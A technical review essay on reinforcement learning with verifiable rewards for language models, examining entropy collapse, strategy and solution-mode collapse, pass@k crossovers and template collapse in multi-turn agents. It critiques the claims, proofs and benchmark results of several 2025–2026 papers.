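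*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy correlates with the diversity of a model's responses. But policy entropy is an average per token, and small uncertainties add up over a long answer. An average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 tokens gives a total of 10 nats, the same uncertainty as choosing among about 22,000 equally likely answers. Rollouts can therefore still differ when the average is close to zero.

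Similar rollouts can get different rewards, since one changed digit can turn a pass into a fail. The chance that all rollouts in a group get the same reward depends only on the pass rate, so low entropy removes the signal only if it moves the pass rates on individual prompts towards 0 or 1.

Researchers have measured parts of this chain but have not shown that one step causes the next. The rise in unanimous groups in Yu and colleagues' logs, for instance, may simply reflect learning. Cui and colleagues filtered out unanimous groups, so every group they trained on contained both right and wrong answers. Accuracy still levelled off. The filter may have left fewer groups to learn from, but a lack of contrast within them can't explain the plateau. (Low entropy might also do harm by making the model abandon alternative methods of solution, even while its rewards remain mixed.)

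### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

A model's entropy may already be low when RLVR begins. Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, and then apply reinforcement learning to the version with the highest pass@1. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) argues that this version can be the worst starting point.

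They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved versions of it at points ranging from 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps, using eight rollouts per group. The table shows averages over three seeds on 40 test problems. The tests during GRPO used 20 attempts per problem, and the others used 128.

| Passes | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
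|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

To explain the result, Aphale and Liu calculate the pass rate below which most groups are unanimous. For groups of eight, it is the smaller solution of

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸ = 0.5

which is p = 0.083. Groups of 16 lower the threshold to 0.042 and groups of 32 to 0.021, so doubling the group size roughly halves it.

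In one seed, the most heavily fine-tuned model's pass rate fell from 18.7% before GRPO to 8.5% at step 50 and 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, 85% of groups would be unanimous according to the formula. Aphale and Liu calculated this share from the average pass rate on the test problems and did not count it during training. Pass rates on the training problems may differ.

The threshold also can't explain why the pass rate fell. At a pass rate of 18.7%, 19% of groups would be unanimous, and at 8.5%, slightly under half would be. The pass rate therefore more than halved while most groups still had a signal. Zero advantages should leave a model roughly unchanged, not make it much worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, caused further damage, but they did not test this. The model could also still improve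 afterwards, since its pass@10 rose from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400.

They also say that the rollouts had become nearly identical, but the test scores contradict this. At step 200, pass@10 was almost nine times pass@1. If the model had given nearly the same answer every time, ten attempts would have succeeded hardly more often than one. The two scores are consistent with 16 successes spread over 12 problems, out of 20 attempts at each of 40 problems. The answers still varied, but nearly all of them were wrong. The entropy measurements can't show how much whole answers varied because they cover only the first token of each.

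The size of the effect is also uncertain. The versions with the least and most fine-tuning differ by 32 points in peak pass@10, but by only 4 points in the more thorough test after training. Still, the version with the highest initial pass@1 finished last in both comparisons, which is a good reason not to choose a starting point by pass@1 alone.

A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with pass rates between 35% and 41%, well above the threshold. GRPO slightly improved all four versions tested, as the theory predicts, although a better model might have avoided the problem for other reasons.

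Aphale and Liu tried raising entropy before GRPO, but it did not help. They used label smoothing, which trains the model to spread a little probability evenly over every possible token. In the single run they report, this raised the initial pass@1 of the most heavily fine-tuned version to 60.0%, but its pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 21.4%. At a 60% pass rate, fewer than 2% of groups are all correct or all incorrect, so a shortage of mixed groups can't have started the decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also failed, lowering the peak from 52.7% to 46.1%.

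### Changing which updates get through

The simplest remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit, as *DAPO* does. With the usual margin of 0.2, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. A margin of 0.28 allows 0.0128. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because its probability can't exceed 1. The upper limit therefore mainly restrains unlikely tokens, and making those more likely would raise entropy.

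Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, found empirically that clipping at the upper limit tended to block updates that would have raised entropy, while clipping at the lower limit tended to block updates that would have lowered it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion through mathematical analysis. Clipping isn't the original cause of the collapse, though, because entropy fell just as sharply when Xu and colleagues trained with one update per batch, so that clipping never took effect.

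Cui and colleagues instead act on a small number of tokens that contribute most to the covariance. They give each token the score

(log π − mean log π) × (A − mean A)

where the means cover the whole batch. In the first step of one run, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Their Clip-Cov method picks 0.02% of tokens at random from those with high scores and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the very highest scores.

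These methods probably protect different tokens than their motivation suggests. Because log π can't exceed zero, the first factor is at most about the average entropy. Xu and colleagues' runs began at an entropy of 0.25 nats, where a token in a correct answer could score at most about 0.25 × 2.65 = 0.66 (2.65 is the largest advantage in a group of eight). Clip-Cov selects only tokens that score between 1 and 5. At that entropy, these must be almost entirely unlikely tokens in wrong answers, for which both factors are negative. The method would therefore mainly stop training from suppressing rare tokens for appearing in wrong answers.

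Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives simple averages of their scores, which differ from the published averages by up to 1.3 points.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| Raised upper limit | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 |

The improvement was larger on the 32-billion-parameter model, where KL-Cov raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 21.8% to 36.8%. The raised limit reached 35.6% on that test but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.2% to 77.2%.

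### Rewarding, balancing or steering entropy

An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for uncertainty, is hard to tune. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a coefficient of 0.001 had little effect, and one of 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not outperform the other methods. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage. This gives more credit to tokens at uncertain points, such as "because" or "however", without directly training the model to be uncertain.

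Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If the increases in a batch total U and the decreases total D, it calculates

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

It then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. With U = 1 and D = 3, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the batch leaves entropy unchanged to first order.

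On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OPEFO averaged 52.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for GRPO with the same single update per batch. It is doubtful that rebalancing caused all of this gain. Xu and colleagues report that λ was always positive and averaged about 0.001, which means it can have exceeded 0.01 on at most a tenth of the steps. Fixing λ at 0.001 gave 49.8%, no better than single-update GRPO. (Their own comparison makes the fixed value look helpful, but its baseline row repeats the scores of ordinary GRPO.)

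Li and colleagues control entropy more forcefully with Entrocraft, a method that sets a target entropy range for each stage of training. When entropy is below the range, Entrocraft discards the answers with positive advantages and learns only from the wrong ones. When entropy is above the range, it does the reverse. After 400,000 training samples, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 79.9% on MATH-500 and 16.2% on AIME 2025 with Entrocraft, compared with 76.6% and 9.4% with GRPO. Clip-Cov briefly led on MATH-500, but then its entropy rose sharply and its score fell from 79.7% to 77.5%.

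According to Entrocraft's theory, pushing down an answer raises entropy if the model gave that answer a high enough probability. This is true of a single sample, but it doesn't fully explain why learning only from wrong answers works. In the three-token example with A correct, samples of A change the expected logits by +0.063, −0.042 and −0.021, while samples of B and C change them by +0.147, −0.098 and −0.049. The second set of changes is larger but has exactly the same direction, because a baseline doesn't alter the expected gradient. Both sets therefore lower entropy on average. Entrocraft does raise entropy in practice, so the cause must be something the calculation leaves out, such as large steps, clipping or a change in how much each prompt counts.

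### Whether low entropy causes the plateau

Xu and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only partly fit the idea that low entropy is the main obstacle. If it were, methods that raise entropy should generally help, and runs in which it collapses should do badly.

| Method | Entropy during training | Average accuracy | Pass@32 on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | Collapsed | 45.5% | 59.8% |
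| GRPO, one update per batch | Collapsed | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus | Rose sharply late in training | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Raised upper limit | Fell less, but oscillated | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| OPEFO | Steady | 52.4% | 62.4% |

Reducing the number of updates per batch to one raised accuracy by 4.6 points, although it did not prevent the collapse and these runs also used a higher learning rate. Adding OPEFO then raised accuracy by half that amount. The entropy bonus and the raised limit improved average accuracy over ordinary GRPO but lowered pass@32, the measure that should benefit most from wider exploration.

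Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between performance and the level of entropy their methods produced. Li and colleagues also argue that entropy change is not directly tied to performance, because a model can improve while its entropy stays level or rises. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which minimizing entropy improved results. In single-problem experiments, Wang and colleagues did the opposite, training with an entropy bonus and no reward, and saw a large gain. Such gains may come from easy corrections to format or repetition, so neither result is strong evidence of how entropy affects the learning of new problems.

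High entropy can also be useless. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. Uncertainty helps only if some of the alternatives the model tries are better than its usual choice, and average entropy doesn't measure that. Average entropy is a particularly poor guide for agents, which act over many steps.

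How quickly entropy falls may matter more than how low it gets. Li and colleagues compared a fixed entropy target of 0.5 nats with targets that declined over the run. Training with the fixed target became unstable after about 200,000 samples, which they attribute to a shortage of wrong answers to learn from. A steady decline from 0.6–0.7 nats to 0.1–0.2 worked best, so even in the most successful run, the model's word choices were fairly certain by the end.

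## When training concentrates on one way of solving a problem

A model can keep varying its wording while solving a problem the same way every time, so token entropy is a poor measure of how many methods it still uses. Several studies from 2026 examined the methods directly and found that RLVR usually leaves a model using fewer of them, but they differ on how much harm this does.

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports that accuracy rose for a long period and then fell abruptly. This happened with two model families, Qwen and Phi, and with five training recipes: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO (which clips updates to whole answers instead of single tokens), and GRPO with either of two penalties for drifting from the starting model. The paper attributes the fall to the model losing all but one strategy for each problem. There is good evidence that strategies become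 concentrated, but the paper's proof that this must ruin accuracy doesn't work.

### How one strategy pulls ahead

Huang and colleagues define a strategy by how rollouts affect one another during training. Write U for ∇log π, the direction that makes a rollout more probable. An update on rollout j, with learning rate η and advantage A, changes the log-probability of rollout i by about

η Aⱼ (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

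If the product Uᵢ · Uⱼ is positive, reinforcing either rollout also reinforces the other. Two rollouts belong to the same strategy if their product is positive and they have nearly the same products with all the other rollouts.

These groups roughly match what a person would call a method. A language model sorted correct MATH-500 solutions by method, and pairs of solutions with the same method had much larger products than pairs with different methods. Solutions that share a method also share a lot of wording, which may explain part of the match.

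A strategy can pull ahead even if it is no better than its rivals. Take the simplified model behind the entropy calculations, in which each option has its own logit. If two strategies with probabilities ν₁ and ν₂ always pass, both have an advantage of 1 − p, and each step widens the gap between their logits by

η(1 − p)(ν₁ − ν₂)

The more common strategy gains probability simply because the model samples it more often. This effect weakens as the model's pass rate rises. For the same difference in probability between the strategies, the effect is a tenth as large at a pass rate of 98% as at 80%.

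d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe the same feedback loop. They point out that a pass/fail reward doesn't itself favour having one solution over several, so the concentration comes from the way training proceeds. Once a strategy is rare, it also drops out of the samples. One with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of groups of 16.

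Huang and colleagues prove a stronger result for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. After a short initial period, one strategy almost certainly has nearly all the probability on a given question. They prove this by tracking the average advantage over all strategies and showing that it drifts upwards until the best strategy dominates.

The proof assumes that every strategy has a different average advantage. But with GRPO and a pass/fail reward, a strategy's average advantage on a problem depends only on how often it succeeds, so two strategies that always succeed have the same average advantage. The average reward can then reach its maximum while the model still uses both. The feedback loop may still favour one of them, but more slowly than in the proof.

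The timing is also wrong, because the proof describes an initial period of training and the drops in accuracy came late. The proof takes the average gradient over the whole dataset to be about as large as the gradient of a single rollout, which makes this period roughly 1/(ηL²) steps, where η is the learning rate and L is the length of a rollout in tokens. At the paper's learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that is about one step for 1,024 tokens and far less than one for 8,192, ignoring constants that the proof doesn't specify.

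### Whether accuracy requires several strategies

A model that always uses one reliable method should still get the right answer. To explain the drop, Huang and colleagues therefore need a second theorem, which sets a minimum number of usable strategies. For a test of N questions, the minimum is proportional to

m N^(P − γ)

Here m is the smallest number of strategies the model had for any question before training, P is the model's accuracy, and γ is the chance that a strategy for one question produces the correct answer to another. The paper argues that training pushes the number of strategies below m, so accuracy has to fall.

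But a model with one method per question easily satisfies the bound. Strategies for different questions count separately in the theorem, so this model has N strategies. With m = 4, the value Huang and colleagues use, the constant in the proof gives a required minimum of at most 1.28 N^(P − γ). At 80% accuracy on the 500 questions of MATH-500, that is at most 185 strategies, well below the model's 500. The bound would rule out one method per question only at accuracies above 96%.

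The proof derives the factor m by assuming that the strategy probabilities have hardly changed since training began, so m doesn't come from accuracy either. In the first theorem, however, those probabilities collapse onto one strategy over the same period. The two theorems therefore contradict each other about how much the model has changed, and would even if every answer were correct.

Other models can also be highly accurate with little variety in their answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems, each with several valid answers, and sampled eight answers per problem. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average.

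In Huang and colleagues' example of a collapsed model, the fault is in the arithmetic rather than the strategy. Asked for the eighth term of a geometric sequence, the model chose a valid method and correctly reached 273,375/703,125, but then simplified this to 9/25 instead of 243/625. One example can't establish the cause, but general damage to the model could produce both repetitive solutions and lower accuracy.

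### A warning index and a remedy

Measuring strategies directly during training would be too expensive, so Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper index. For each of the G rollouts in a group, they take v, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's logits, and calculate

MEI = ‖Σ vᵢ‖² / Σ ‖vᵢ‖²

The index is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and G if they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, based on the values for two models before RLVR. With 16 gradients of equal length, an average cosine similarity of 0.0009 would trigger the alarm.

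In a GRPO run, the index passed the threshold early in training, then surged before accuracy collapsed. The surge may be a useful warning, but the threshold was crossed so early that the crossing gives little indication of when accuracy will drop. Repeated wording could also raise the index, even if the model had not lost any methods.

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another language model suggests four methods for each problem, without doing any calculations. Separate groups of rollouts then try each method. The second part is a penalty that keeps the four methods growing at similar rates. It measures how much the average log-probability of each method's correct answers has changed since the start, and converts the four changes into shares with a softmax. If one method's average has risen by 2 and the others haven't changed, its share is 71%, and the penalty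 pushes its log-probability down and the others' up. If all four rise equally, the penalty has no effect.

The table compares Mesh Learning with the best of the five standard recipes on each test.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, best standard | Qwen2.5-7B, Mesh | Qwen3-4B, best standard | Qwen3-4B, Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
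| MATH-500 | 71.8% | 73.4% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.3% | 36.7% | 45.8% | 47.9% |

Mesh Learning also beat GRPO and DAPO on a Phi model, by 3.3 to 11.5 points. Suggesting methods without the penalty brought little or no improvement, so the balancing seems to matter. The clearest sign of a wider range of methods is pass@128, where Mesh Learning on Qwen3-4B led the other recipes by 32.6 points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025.

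However, some of the scores look odd. Three MATH-500 scores are identical to one decimal place with and without the suggested methods, which would be surprising in separate runs. With four attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, scores should be multiples of about 0.83 points, but several, such as 10.3% and 43.7%, are not. The methods may well work even though the theory behind them fails, but they need an independent test.

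### Fewer routes, including some that look new

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, counted the different methods that appeared in a model's solutions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before and after training. A language model identified the method in each answer and grouped the answers by method, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic.

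The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the decrease. On one programming question, the original model used three routes, while the trained model used only one across its 16 answers. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a route that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, all of the original model's answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

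A model may be able to use a method that doesn't appear in 16 of its answers. If the original model uses a method 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 answers will include it, and a second set of 16 answers from the same model would also contain some methods missing from the first. Binary search did become much more common, but the original model could have used it up to about 17% of the time and it could still plausibly have been absent from the 16 answers.

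To explain these changes, Cheng and colleagues use a model with two stages. The policy first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. Training changes the preferences among strategies, and these changes carry over to a new question according to how closely it resembles the training questions. Let S be the set of strategies with the most support from those similar questions. With a very small penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained model uses only the strategies in S, in their original proportions. If π₀ is the original policy, its chance of choosing a strategy that works on the new question becomes

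π₀(strategies in S that work) / π₀(all strategies in S)

Suppose a model chooses strategy A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and training rewards B and C equally but not A. Afterwards, the model chooses B 97.5% of the time and C 2.5%. On a new question that only C can solve, the success rate rises from 1% to 2.5%, and pass@64 rises from 47% to 80%. On a question that only A can solve, the success rate falls from 60% to zero. Training can therefore increase coverage on one benchmark and reduce it on another without adding any new strategies.

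This explains the harm more convincingly than a minimum number of strategies does, because the damage depends on whether the surviving strategies suit the new question. It also suggests a milder outcome than Huang and colleagues predict, since equally successful strategies survive together. Cheng and colleagues find that without the penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most common at the start. But the library of strategies is fixed by assumption, so the model can't show whether real training ever creates a new one.

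The coverage results vary as expected from the model. The most common pattern, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 (the share of problems solved on a single attempt) with a lower pass@1024 (the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts). On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

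### The problems that fall to zero

If the trained model scores higher at pass@1 and the original scores higher at large k, their pass@k curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether such crossovers could be due to chance. Separate error bars at each k can't determine this, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers. Yang compared the models problem by problem and required evidence of both a gain at small k and a loss at larger k.

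Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one narrowly met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for multiple tests. The token limit had a large effect. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 12.2% of answers from DeepScaleR-1.5B, but 30.6% of answers from the original model it was trained from. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a well-supported one at 32,000.

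Yang then used 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 answers to each and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table shows the trained model's lead over the original in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Where the loss begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | k between 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | k between 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No supported loss |
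| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No supported loss |

The whole deficit at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the original model could solve but that fell to zero successes after training. Most other hard problems became easier. Among problems that the original model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts, the success rate on those that remained solvable typically rose by a factor of two to seven.

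Some zeros will occur by chance, since a model with a true pass rate of 1 in 128 on a problem has a 37% chance of failing all 128 attempts. Yang fitted distributions of pass rates that allow for this. In the clearest case, which chance can't explain, the original model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL-1.5B solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

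On the problems where accuracy fell to zero, the trained models nearly always finished their answers normally but kept giving the same wrong result, often the original model's most common mistake. Even when Yang gave the models up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from, accuracy on most of these problems didn't recover.

Equally hard problems can end up with different success rates after training, partly because the original model's wrong answers are more concentrated on some problems than on others. Suppose training squares the probability of each answer and rescales the total to 1. If the correct answer starts at 10% and a single wrong answer has the other 90%, the correct answer falls to 1.2%. If 90 wrong answers have 1% each, it rises to 53%. Yang derives a more general formula that includes the reward, in which concentrated mistakes also make a problem harder to recover.

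### Whether RLVR expands what a model can do

Crossovers became central to a dispute about what RLVR teaches. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that original models solved more problems than their trained versions when both were given many attempts per problem (large k). They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the original model limits what the trained one can solve. However, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that much longer training widened coverage, with large gains generally on tasks where the original model did badly.

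The 2026 measurements count against any general rule that training narrows coverage or that it widens it. Yang tested four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used, and all four appeared to show a crossover, but three of the crossovers were too uncertain to rely on. The BoxNet result shows that coverage can rise substantially. But the model released with *ProRL* lost coverage on Yang's competition problems, so long training doesn't prevent narrowing on every task.

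The narrowing doesn't always disappear with more attempts, either. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and tested it on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the original model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by imitating written solutions stayed ahead throughout. This suggests further training doesn't have to narrow coverage, although written solutions can also teach the model methods it wouldn't have found itself.

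It is still unclear whether RLVR creates abilities that a model completely lacked before training. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a pass rate of 0.3%, and training may have made that rare success more common. Correct answers can also be lucky guesses. Random guessing would solve 64% of AIME problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, so pass@1024 can greatly overstate how many problems a model can reason through. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would make these comparisons more informative.

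### How lost variety affects later updates

Like low entropy, a loss of alternative solutions removes GRPO's signal only if it changes how often the model succeeds. Yang found problems on which the model was stuck on one wrong answer. If such a problem were in the training set, nearly all its groups would contain only wrong answers, and the model would have almost no chance of learning the right one.

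d'Aliberti and colleagues studied this with ModeBench, a set of tasks in which the verifier identifies which valid solution the model has found as well as whether it is correct. They measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ. After training Qwen2.5-3B, this measure of variety was lower in 14 of 15 comparisons, across three algorithms and five kinds of task. In Python programming, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 afterwards.

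One remedy is to store one correct example of each solution the model discovers during training. Training then raises the average log-probability per token of each stored solution, giving all solutions to a problem equal weight regardless of how often the model found them. This replay is separate from the ordinary update, so it still reinforces a solution that no longer appears in new rollouts. Re:Max combines this replay with MaxRL, which gives more weight to rare successes.

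On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% relative to a version of GRPO without replay and produced 1.9 times as many effective solutions. Re:Max also increased the share of rollout groups containing both right and wrong answers, based on an audit of every group during training.

The extra signal probably comes more from repeated training on stored solutions than from variety. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, variety was lower, but overall accuracy was about the same. Replaying correct solutions makes the model more likely to solve a hard problem again, so some groups of attempts that would have been all wrong become a mix of right and wrong, even if the model has only one way to solve the problem.

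Variety was more useful when the task changed. In one test, a model gave eight answers to a problem, and then an option was removed from the problem, such as a colour from a graph or an ingredient from a recipe. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked.

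## When noise outweighs the signal in multi-step tasks

Variety in a model's answers is useful only if the answers respond to the problem. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that act over several turns and see the result of each action before choosing the next. They found that an agent's reasoning can stay varied while depending less and less on the particular task, which they call template collapse. In a box-pushing puzzle, for example, the agent might write several different plans that would suit any other puzzle equally well.

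They blame a low signal-to-noise ratio and propose training only on the prompts where rewards differ most. This often helped, but their measurements cast doubt on part of the explanation.

### Entropy and mutual information

Let X be everything the agent has seen so far and Z the reasoning it writes next. The total variety of the reasoning has two parts:

H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z)

The conditional entropy, H(Z | X), measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. Ordinary entropy monitoring tracks only the conditional entropy.

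Suppose there are four equally likely puzzles, and the agent chooses between two equally likely plans for each. At first, every puzzle has its own two plans. After training, the agent uses the same two plans for all four.

| | Entropy for one puzzle | Entropy over all puzzles | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate plans | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Shared plans | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

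Entropy for a single puzzle hasn't changed, but the plan no longer reveals anything about which puzzle the agent is solving.

Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the probability the model assigns to each reasoning text under every prompt in a batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of reasoning texts that are most probable under the prompt that produced them. With 64 prompts, complete template collapse would reduce it to chance, 1.56%. A second measure averages the difference between each text's log-probability per token under its own prompt and under a mixture of all the prompts.

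Neither measure shows whether the agent uses the input well. Copying the puzzle into the reasoning would raise both, and a sound method that works on every puzzle could lower them. The measures also leave out the agent's actions, which may still depend on the puzzle when the reasoning is formulaic.

In runs without filtering, retrieval accuracy fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, drift penalties and filter strengths, the best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The +0.39 correlation is modest, and some of it may arise because filtering raises both mutual information and success. Individual runs could also go against this trend. In one set of Sokoban runs, the most successful run had a success rate of 45% and a retrieval accuracy of 0.36, while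 an unfiltered run had a success rate of 17% and a retrieval accuracy of 0.54.

### What drowns out the signal

The signal-to-noise account starts from a bound much like Razin and colleagues'. If RV is the variance of the reward between attempts at the same prompt, the expected task gradient g satisfies

‖g‖ ≤ √RV × √E‖∇log π‖²

Low reward variance limits the task gradient, but the entropy bonus and the penalty for drifting from the starting model don't depend on the reward, so they stay just as strong. Wang and colleagues argue that these regularization terms then dominate the update and make the model's outputs for different inputs more alike. For instance, an entropy bonus lowers the mutual information between inputs and outputs if it increases the variety of outputs for each input more than the variety of outputs overall.

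To test this, they sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. As predicted, the task gradient grew with the variance and the regularization gradient stayed flat. But an earlier version of the paper, *RAGEN-v2*, plots regularization gradients on a scale that ends at 0.1, while its scales for task gradients end at 9 for GRPO and 24 for another algorithm. Both versions report that task gradients were still substantial when the variance was close to zero. Random variation between attempts therefore looks like a larger source of noise than regularization.

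A weak gradient can still matter if it always points in the same direction. Over 400 updates, steps of size 0.1 in one direction add up to 40, about as far as steps of size 2 in random directions would typically move the model. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the regularization gradient's direction was that consistent.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also create noise, as it can inflate the small reward for compiling in Tan's Dafny training. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, finishing earns 10 points and each action loses 0.1 points. If all the attempts fail in the same way, but half use nine actions and half use ten, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had solved the puzzle.

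Another theorem in *RAGEN-2* doesn't establish what it is meant to. It bounds the signal-to-noise ratio above by √G × √RV/σ, where G is the number of attempts, RV is the reward variance, and σ² is the part of that variance due to luck. Since RV includes σ², the bound is never below √G. With 16 attempts, it is 4 even when the reward is pure luck. Replacing RV with the part of the variance that comes from real differences between attempts would repair the argument.

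### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The proposed filter ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps those at the top until their variances add up to a set share of the batch total, usually 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 4, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total is 12 and the target is 10.8, so the filter keeps the first three. Unlike *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling, it drops prompts with small differences in reward as well as those with none, and it doesn't draw replacements.

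Wang and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-3B, with eight prompts and 16 attempts per prompt in each update. Their seven tasks included online shopping, web search and programming, but the main comparison covers four: mathematics questions, the Countdown number game, and two tasks that take several turns, Sokoban and FrozenLake. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses slippery ice. PPO is an older algorithm that uses a second network to predict the baseline, and Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The table gives the highest success rate (%) during training, without and then with the filter.

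| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Mathematics | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

The filter helped most on Sokoban, and it shortened each training step by 26% to 41% because fewer attempts entered the gradient calculation. The small differences in the table mean little, since runs with the same stated settings varied by several points. On Sokoban, the filter helped GRPO, which divides by each group's standard deviation, but not Dr. GRPO, which skips that step. This would make sense if the filter mainly removed noise that the division had amplified, but PPO doesn't divide this way either and gained even more than GRPO.

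Some of the filter's gain on Sokoban may come from compensating for too few puzzles in each batch. When Wang and colleagues divided the same 128 attempts among 32 puzzles instead of eight, the model's success rate was 24.2% without the filter, slightly higher than the 23.6% with eight puzzles and the filter. Adding the filter with 32 puzzles raised it to 27.4%.

The best evidence for the filter comes from four Sokoban runs that each trained on a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. From the highest quarter to the lowest, success was 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and mutual information fell from each quarter to the next. These results show that the model learned more from prompts with higher variance, but not that regularization caused the difference, since the model would learn little from prompts with almost no difference in reward anyway.

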